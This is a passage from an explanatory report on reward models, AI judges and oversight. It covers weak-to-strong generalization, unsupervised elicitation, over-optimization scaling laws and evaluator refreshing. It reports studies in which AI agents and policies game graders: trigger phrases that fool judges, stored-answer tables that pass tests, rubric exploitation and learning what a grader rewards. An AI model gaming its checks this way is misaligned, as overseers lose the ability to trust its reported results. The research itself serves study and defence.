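The PGR of 0.97 should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions to the scorer as often as they liked, so the test data effectively guided their search, and some of them found ways to game the score. A fairer test is to apply the finished methods to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached PGRs of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The code result was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied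 on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems and data on which answers people found helpful. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of asking for those preferences, a one-word choice between A and B, was too crude.

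These results are strong evidence that reward modelling is not stuck at a PGR of 10%. The student could make the right distinctions, and some training procedures got it to use them without correct labels. But the agents found those procedures by checking hundreds of hours of attempts against the correct answers. Someone training an evaluator for work that can't be checked would have to choose a procedure without such answers, or hope that one chosen on checkable tasks will carry over.

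### Correct labels on easy cases

Developers who can label easy cases correctly don't have to train on a weak teacher's mistaken labels. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on the hard questions. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easier mathematics problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones. Both results are evidence that training on easy cases can transfer to hard ones when the questions have definite answers, and the hard cases require more knowledge or more steps but are judged by the same standard of correctness.

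*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) had already shown how such results can mislead. It used 69 pairs of datasets, each with one set for training a reward model and a different one for testing it. The reward model had to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, so guessing would give 50%. LLaMA-30B, trained on easy visual-pattern puzzles presented as text, reached 75% on much harder ones. When trained instead on Python programming instructions, it chose correctly on 84% of questions about American history.

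Programming and history have so little in common that the model seems to have learned something general, and the obvious candidate is whether a response follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues then wrote cases to test this. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but it adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the response that went for the reward, as a character in an internet text might.

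The reward models also typically preferred responses with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds easy to predict. This preference works reasonably well on most ordinary datasets, since a correct answer about the Civil War, for example, is usually more predictable than an incorrect one. A reward model trained on Python questions can therefore generalize to history questions without learning to judge whether a response follows instructions. On most of the history questions, the more predictable response was also the one that followed the instructions, so the test was less demanding than the difference between the subjects suggested.

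Clymer and colleagues also tried to separate what a model can do from what its training brings out. They define

elicitation = S / T

where S is the accuracy on the test task after training on the other dataset, and T is the best accuracy reached by training on examples of the test task itself. If S is 60% and T is 90%, elicitation is 0.67. The model evidently can make most of the distinctions, but the original training didn't get it to score by them. A low T would suggest instead that it lacks the ability. (Training on the test task may also teach the model something new, so T can overstate what it knew before. The researchers kept that training to 650 examples at most.)

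They collected the 15 most difficult pairs into a benchmark. Methods that worked with the model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but were still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs. LLaMA-30B is far behind current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's reward models would perform. The experiment still demonstrates well that accuracy on a distant subject is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule, unless the test includes cases where that rule and the alternatives give different answers.

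### Three complications that benchmarks leave out

The most thorough recent test of these hopes comes from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too convenient, because truth is the most noticeable difference between examples, right and wrong examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these conveniences and tested both easy-to-hard methods and unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model knows without using any labels. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as assistants, and the models had to judge each claim without first reasoning in writing.

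Some of the methods prompt the model directly. The prompt states a claim and ends with "I think this claim is", and the score is the log probability of a positive answer minus that of a negative one. Few-shot prompts begin with several answered examples. Since correct answers are unavailable, the "bootstrapped" version fills in the examples with the model's own answers from an earlier round, and repeats this several times.

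Other methods use linear probes, which take their scores from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The researchers present each claim twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False", and record the activations φ⁺ and φ⁻. From each they subtract the average for its group, so that the added word does not swamp everything else. A probe is a direction w in the space of activations, and it gives the claim the score

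w · (φ⁺ − φ⁻)

The methods differ in how they choose w. The easy-to-hard probe learned it from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. One unsupervised probe takes the direction in which the pairs differ most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). Another, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains for consistency. It converts the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ that the claim is true and p⁻ that it is false, and looks for the direction that minimizes

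(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about one, and the second term is small when either probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Truth fits this formula because a claim and its denial can't both be right, but many other properties fit it too. If the prompt mentions that a professor favours one answer, for example, the professor either agrees or disagrees with each claim, and never both. A probe for the professor's opinion can therefore reach the same low loss as a probe for truth, and which one training produces depends on how strongly the model represents each.

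#### A feature more noticeable than truth

The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They gave the 8-billion-parameter model a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem and had it choose the better one. In one version, the prompt included a claim that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in a randomly chosen solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than two.

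The model and the problems were the same throughout, so the model's mathematical knowledge had not changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was more salient, meaning more prominent in the model's representation of the text, than punctuation or tense. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on correct labels, but this did not protect it either. Its training statements were about which number is larger and never mentioned a professor, so none of them was a separating case.

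*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that a model's answers can track the wrong property even when the prompt "clearly states" the desired concept. One experiment used LIAR, a dataset of political claims labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave answers that agreed more with the labels for leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was "factually correct", the answers still agreed more with the labels for leaning, except with ensembles of PCA probes. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the labels for toxicity about as well as, or better than, those for explicitness.

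The prompt's wording affects the activations, but the rule for choosing a probe's w doesn't take that wording into account. PCA selects the largest difference and CCS a consistent one, whatever the question was. If asking about facts makes factual correctness more prominent but political leaning is more prominent still, the probe will track political leaning. Prompting lets the model respond to the question, but a base model has learned only to continue text, and its continuation may depend on the most striking feature of the statement. Bootstrapping can then feed such answers back as examples.

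Some of the failure on LIAR could also be because an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the facts needed to check many politicians' claims. That explanation is less convincing for the comments, because recognizing sexual content requires no research.

A concept can also be too obscure for these methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers tested it on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The model surely knew the word "sun", but it had no way to tell that this was the intended distinction. A few labels would have supplied that information, which is the best argument for keeping checkable outcomes in the process.

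#### Lopsided training data

Many evaluators have to spot rare failures. To simulate this, Canavan and colleagues took sequences of ten computer commands from an earlier study, in which an AI model either did its assigned task or secretly tried to download and run dummy malware. They trained the unsupervised methods on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

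When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those sequences. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe trained on comparisons of numbers reached 0.87. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, although training on balanced data could reach 0.75.

The figure of 0.87 is the study's best evidence for transfer, and it is striking because "larger than" has nothing to do with malware. However, a weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe might gain some accuracy by responding to that model's style.

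Imbalanced training data did not always reduce accuracy. On the mathematics problems, the CCS and PCA probes were at least as accurate when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on balanced data, but significantly less accurate when trained only on correct solutions. The researchers had expected both kinds of imbalance to reduce accuracy. If every claim in the training set is false, subtracting the group averages should remove the information about truth along with the effect of the added word. They did not explain why training only on incorrect solutions worked, so developers have little basis for predicting which kind of imbalance will reduce accuracy.

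#### Questions without an answer

An evaluator should also be unsure when there is nothing to be sure about. The researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and gave both to the larger model. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and opinions in between. If G is the set of scores for mathematics, P the set for opinions, and X an equal mixture of the two, then

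relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var measures how widely the scores spread. Three simple patterns show how the measure behaves:

| Scores for mathematics | Scores for opinions | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Half +4, half −4 | All 0 | 1 |
| Half +4, half −4 | Half +4, half −4 | 0.5 |
| All +4 | All −4 | 0 |

Some methods ranked the mathematics answers well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%, meaning it was about as confident about politics as about arithmetic. CCS partly learned to tell mathematics from politics, as in the last row. According to the researchers' summary, bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is troubling behavior for an evaluator when the user has no settled intention.

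#### Two attempts at a remedy

One idea was to train a probe on unlabelled hard cases and labelled easy ones together. The hard cases were meant to show which concepts are prominent, and the easy labels to rule out the wrong ones. The other idea was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some had found the right concept, and weight them by either their agreement with the rest or their accuracy on the easy cases. Both ideas sometimes helped, as with the PCA ensembles on LIAR, but neither helped reliably.

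Agreement among probes is not much use if most of them respond to the same proxy, and easy labels help only if they include cases where the proxy and the correct label disagree. Researchers who combine these methods therefore still need to know something about the likely proxies in advance.

The study did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and its models date from 2024. A current AI judge that reasons before it answers would probably be harder to distract with a professor's opinion. Mixing school mathematics with political opinions is also artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. The more lasting result is that methods with good scores on standard benchmarks got worse when the study removed a convenience that real work often lacks. Developers might not notice such a decline if they have no correct answers for comparison.

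### The dispute over relying on transfer

In each of these experiments, researchers checked the results against known answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers work where that is impossible. The paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, examines the plan to have AI agents do alignment research and help decide whether the next model is safe to deploy.

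Such research, they argue, is full of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Without the second problem, people could still give good feedback. For example, it is hard to specify what makes a picture contain a bus, but people recognize buses reliably. They are much less reliable at judging how far an experiment on one model applies to its successor, or how strong the evidence from ten studies is when they all share an assumption.

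Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They can't judge the designs well, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can check. The two tasks seem closely related, so skill at predicting results may carry over to designing experiments. But if the existing tests detect only whether a model *sounds* honest, the agent will learn to predict how honest a model sounds, and even perfect predictions won't reveal that the tests measure the wrong thing. To find out whether the skill carried over, the developers would have to judge the agent's designs, which they can't do well.

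The Institute's researchers also reject the common argument that models show transfer when they become good at writing after training largely on checkable tasks. People can judge most writing, so feedback on similar writing explains the improvement at least as well. Training directly on flawed judgements doesn't help either, because it removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. In science, later results usually correct bad judgement, but an overconfident safety assessment may lead to the deployment of a dangerous model before that happens.

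Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who took part in both the 2023 and the 2026 weak-to-strong studies, is more hopeful. In the subtitle of his post *Alignment is not solved*, published some months before the Institute's paper, he writes that it "increasingly looks solvable". But he accepts part of the pessimistic case. He writes that his team worked on hard tasks of this kind for much of 2025 and made little progress, and that the alignment of superintelligence remains unsolved.

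Leike is optimistic because he sets a nearer goal than aligning a superintelligence. People need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, and that model could then work on aligning a superintelligence. Its overseers could still read and understand what it did, because it would work at a human level in a field they know well. Much of the research also has a measurable target. Leike's examples include performance gap recovered (PGR) for weak-to-strong generalization and automated audits for the behaviour of released models. Where good judgement about research is hard to train, developers could let agents try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

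Both sides agree that a high score on checkable tasks doesn't prove competence on tasks that can't be checked, but they disagree about how much of the work must rest on inferring one from the other. Leike thinks experts can recognize mistakes in most human-level research, and that judgements of taste take up only a small fraction of the time. Bowkis and colleagues think experts are already unreliable on some of the judgements that matter most, and that agents make experts less reliable by producing more work, with unfamiliar mistakes that many agents share. Repeating an experiment would not reveal a mistake about what it measures.

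Leike and the Institute's researchers also differ on what can be learned from a number like PGR. Leike sees it as a way to measure progress, while the Institute's researchers point out that somebody must still judge what the number implies for the problem people care about. The results from Anthropic's agents illustrate both points. The agents raised the score far beyond what two researchers had managed in a week, but one of their best methods then made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic discovered this because it had labels to compare the results with.

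The Institute has the better argument about the inference itself. The reward model that generalized from Python to history with 84% accuracy would have looked like a success if nobody had written the cases with the $100 offer. But people wrote those cases without a theory of generalization, which gives some support to Leike's expectation that experts can find mistakes in time, at least while they understand the work well enough to think of such cases.

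Experiments could address part of the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot. Non-experts would supervise the agents' training, and experts would check the results. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after an agent's training cutoff. The agent would have to make the same judgements as the original researchers, and the outcome would already be known.

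## Proxies that reward models and judges learn

The reward models in the GENIES experiments preferred predictable text because predictable answers are usually correct. Other proxies come from the person who supplies the labels, the program that checks the answers, or the criteria a judge uses. It helps to know where a proxy comes from, because better labels won't fix a bad rubric, and improving the rubric won't help if the judge misapplies it.

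| Proxy | How it gets into the evaluator | Example with the date function |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Good answers in the training data tend to share them | Long comments and tidy formatting raise the score |
| Agreement with the rater | The labels record what the rater believed | Code that skips 29 February scores well because reviewers miss the fault |
| Passing a faulty check | The check accepts some wrong answers | The table of ten stored answers scores as well as a repair |
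| Meeting an incomplete rubric | Nobody wrote down a condition that matters | A repair that also deletes payroll records scores well because no criterion forbids it |

### Length, format and wording

Suppose most of the good code repairs in a reward model's training data come with a clear explanation, and most of the bad ones have none. Whether a repair has a clear explanation then predicts its label almost as well as whether it works, and is easier to detect. A policy trained against this reward model will learn to explain all its repairs clearly, including the ones that fail.

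*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a policy trained against a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution as well as the final answer. The policy earned more reward, but 43% of the gain vanished when researchers rephrased its responses. Rephrasing leaves the logic of a solution unchanged, so a large part of the apparent improvement was in the wording.

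In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using only surface features as the reward. They wrote this proxy by hand as a weighted count of citations, legal jargon and words. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. The proxy rewarded length beyond the model's limit of 256 tokens, so responses grew until they reached the limit, which cut off the answer line at the end. The share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The model was right on 66% of the 35 or so questions it still answered, so it had not obviously become worse at law. A higher limit might have preserved many of the lost answers. Because the researchers chose the proxy themselves, the experiment shows how such a proxy can affect a model trained on it, but not how often reward models learn one.

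### Scores read off word probabilities

How much a reward model relies on wording depends partly on how it computes the score. The usual design has a separate scoring head. The language model turns the task and the response into a list of numbers, h, that represents their content, and the head multiplies these by learned weights u to give the score u · h. An implicit reward model has no head. Its score comes from the probabilities that the language model itself gives to the words of the response:

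score(y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here x is the task, y is the response, π is the model after training, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a constant. A response scores well if training has made it more probable. This is convenient because one network serves as both policy and reward model.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types of reward model from the same language models on the same data, and found that the implicit type relied more on the exact words. To see why, suppose a response is a single word and a labeller prefers "correct" to "wrong". Training multiplies the weight of "correct" by 3 and divides the weight of "wrong" by 3, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%.

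| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 40% | 72% | +0.59 |
| wrong | 20% | 4% | −1.61 |
| right | 30% | 18% | −0.51 |
| mistaken | 10% | 6% | −0.51 |

The model has learned to rank "correct" above "wrong", but it gives "right" and "mistaken" the same score. Neither word was in the training pair, and both became less probable as "correct" became more probable. A scoring head can learn to score "right" above "mistaken" because "right" and "correct" have similar representations, so a weight change that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other.

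Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-word responses and fixed representations. An implicit reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on words it has not seen, while a model with a scoring head can rank those words correctly if its representations are well organized. With longer responses, training an implicit model can even lower the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer. One experiment used four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. After both types of model were trained to prefer agreement, they were tested on paraphrases of the responses. The models with a scoring head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while the implicit models got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

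On ordinary chat data, the scoring head also did better than the implicit models when the researchers paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. But when they changed the subject from chat to mathematics or programming, the implicit models did as well or better, so their weakness seems specific to wording. Razin and colleagues also found evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that implicit models do badly because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. On a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, an implicit model recognized valid routes with 99% accuracy but could not produce any.

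### What the rater approves

Like the human simulator in the vault example, a reward model can fit a rater's judgements by predicting them, mistakes included.

Gupta and Joshi report an experiment of this kind in which a strong AI judge, the "gold" judge, stood in for the truth. Policies learned to exploit training judges that gave scores without reasoning first, regardless of the judges' size. When the training judges reasoned first, the policies' outputs also fooled the gold judge and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. The gold judge's verdicts alone would have made this look like a success.

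### Checks that accept wrong answers

Programs that compare answers with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, tests and AI judges more often err by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated search for loopholes found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

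The harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the policy can trigger the errors. Suppose first that the errors are random. If the check accepts a wrong answer with probability f⁺ and rejects a right one with probability f⁻, then right answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻

For the judge above, J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.5. If its errors were random, training would still favour right answers, but with about half the strength. Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

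A checker's error is much more damaging when the policy can trigger it at will. Some AI judges approve a response containing only a colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became that phrase. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers made the checker accept any response containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage.

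An error rate measured before training can therefore be badly misleading, because an assistant that has found the table of stored answers can submit it every time. Labels that reward bluffing have the same weakness, because a model can always say it found no bug.

### Rubrics that leave things out

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates a judge's errors from faults in the rubric it applies. Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not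 affect training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was unearned. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

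The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong judge, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They credited multi-part criteria when the answer met only some of the parts, gave credit for claims that the answer implied but didn't state, and accepted text that was on the right topic but missed the specific point.

The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy improved. When the weak judge supplied the reward, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training.

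A stronger judge did not solve the other problem. For the medical run trained with the strong judge, the panel compared answers from before and after training. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without them, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

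The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for including particular facts or warnings and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers five of the nine scores 0.6. A rambling answer that covers eight and contains a falsehood scores 0.8, and further falsehoods would not lower its score. Even a perfect judge would give these scores, because better judging can remove unearned credit but can't deduct marks for faults that no criterion covers.

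The strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science, so the quality of the judge still matters. The link to the balance of the rubrics is a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by changing the weights. The panel could also be wrong. Its members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but this is weaker evidence that their overall preferences between answers are right.

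### Over-optimization

A proxy does little harm while the policy produces ordinary outputs, because the proxy agrees with true quality on most of them. This agreement gives less protection as the policy searches harder for a high score. Suppose the coding assistant drafts n repairs and submits the one that the reward model scores highest, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. With five drafts, the assistant mostly avoids submitting a bad one, but with fifty thousand, a few will get very high scores because of the reward model's errors, and the assistant will likely submit one of those.

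The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and watched the true score as they optimized against the smaller models. To measure the amount of optimization they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the starting policy's. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

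KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of this divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, the results fitted

true score = d(α − βd)

The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the reward model's errors overtake it. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| d | Number of drafts, n | True score |
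|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

Choosing among six drafts brings three quarters of the possible gain, and choosing among 22,000 brings no more than that. The reward model's own score keeps rising throughout, so it gives no sign that the peak has passed. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted runs of up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The last row of the table is beyond that range, so it is an extrapolation.

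With reinforcement learning, the true score followed a similar curve, d(α − β ln d), but the policy moved much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so values of d are not comparable between the two methods. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores. Making the policy larger hardly changed the value of d at which the true score peaked.

Gao and colleagues attribute this fall in the true score mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model would not produce the fall. Suppose that the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that the noise has a quarter of the true score's variance. Each extra point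 of reward then raises the true score by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points on average, so the policy still improves, but by less than its reward suggests.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' outputs, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimization as "remarkably consistent" across alignment methods and model sizes.

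Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend. Up to about K = ln M, further optimization pays. Beyond that, the data are the limit, and further optimization risks exploiting errors. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the truth, and the peak gain followed the square root of ln M closely. (For the smallest reward models, ln M itself fitted about as well.) If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%, so buying more labels of the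 same kind is an expensive way to improve the peak.

### What a policy inherits from its judge

These curves describe average quality, and an average can hide a large loss on one kind of task. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a policy learns from its grader and carries over to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

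Some graders had the answer key. Others were AI judges about the same size as the policy, which estimated the probability that an answer was right. At the normal threshold, lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain, so the researchers raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it had rated 0.96.

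The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and this judge rejected eleven of the answers. After training, Llama responded "I don't know" to 98% of the other questions about former states' capitals that it had previously answered correctly, including those about Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it had not forgotten the answers.

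To check that the twelve verdicts were responsible, the researchers copied a judge's decisions at a milder setting, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only those twelve. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A developer who monitored only accuracy and the overall refusal rate would have missed this. Using a majority vote of five judges did not help. The two policies lost 85% and 95% of the category because the judges tended to reject the same right answers.

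Knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with untrained ones that sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained on the questions where those answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, were no better than the untrained ones using this rule at choosing which new questions to answer. The grader's knowledge added about one right answer in a hundred. Wrong answers that a lenient judge had rewarded also carried over to almost no other questions.

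On a new question the grader is absent, so the policy can rely only on its own confidence and on patterns it can recognize, such as the kind of question or the form of the answer. A grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the structure of an evaluator's errors matters more than their number. A small bias is also more serious than it looks, because a policy can exaggerate it. Llama, for instance, refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

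Yue and Vance suggest teaching a model to abstain without using a judge. They rewarded a policy for giving the answer on which at least 20 of its 32 samples taken before training agreed, and for abstaining when there was no such answer. On average, this came within 0.2 points of the answer key on a 100-point scale, and the policies kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. It did worse, by 3.4 points, where the model was overconfident, and a policy graded this way cannot discover errors it makes consistently. The experiments covered only short answers, so it is uncertain whether blind spots spread the same way in longer work.

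A judge's preferences can also reach a policy through text that seems unrelated to them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges a favourite animal and had them score lists of invented words or numbers. In 17 of 46 set-ups, the policy's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The models were small and the shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by a few per cent.

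### Refreshing the evaluator

The main reply to these results is that developers can keep updating the evaluator by collecting new judgements on the policy's latest outputs and retraining on them. Once the policy starts to exploit an error, the new data will include examples of that error, which are the separating cases that the original data lacked.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and start each with a fresh reward model, the final true score rises by

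β d ln k

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining and found broadly the predicted pattern, with both over-optimization and the gains decreasing from round to round. Policies that had over-optimized early often failed to recover. Restarting each round from the original policy avoided this, but left less freedom to optimize.

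Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried refreshing on tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In each case the training judge was a copy of the model that became the policy. The possible gain was defined as the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 scores. Training against the fixed weak judge recovered 8% of that gain for the stories and 39% for the research plans. These percentages are high estimates, because the researchers consulted the expert to find the best moment to stop training.

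They then had the expert write reviews of the policy's latest outputs, regularly fine-tuned the judge on those reviews, and continued training. This recovered the whole gain with 3 times fewer expert samples for the stories and 10 times fewer for the research plans. Recovering about 80% of the gain on the stories took up to 20 times fewer expert samples.

Much of the benefit came from the expert's written reasons. A judge trained only on the expert's scores became more accurate after each refresh, but the policy over-optimized against it again within 200 steps. A score of 62 for a story has many possible explanations, and a review that mentions a predictable ending rules most of them out. Merely rewriting the judge's instructions based on the reviews worked less well, recovering up to 35% of the gain. Revisions after the first brought little improvement, and for Haiku the rewritten instructions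 were no better than the originals.

The results cover two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. An AI stood in for the human expert, so "the whole gain" refers only to that AI's scores. Refreshing narrows the gap between the evaluator and the expert, but not the gap between the expert's verdicts and what people intended. Gao and colleagues didn't measure that second gap either, and named this as their main limitation. A refreshed judge should therefore stop relying on many proxies based on length or wording, but it will still use those that the expert also uses.

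The other obstacle is the number of expert reviews needed. To recover the whole gain on the stories, Ye and Benton used 20,000 expert reviews at the start and 10,000 more at each refresh. An AI can easily supply that many, but a human expert could not.

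## Models that learn what the grader rewards

A repair to the date function can score higher because of long comments, agreement with the reviewer or a table of stored answers. A policy could learn these proxies one by one, or it could learn the more general rule of working out what the grader will reward and producing that. This rule fits every verdict the grader gives, including the mistaken ones, as does the proxy "looks right to this reviewer".

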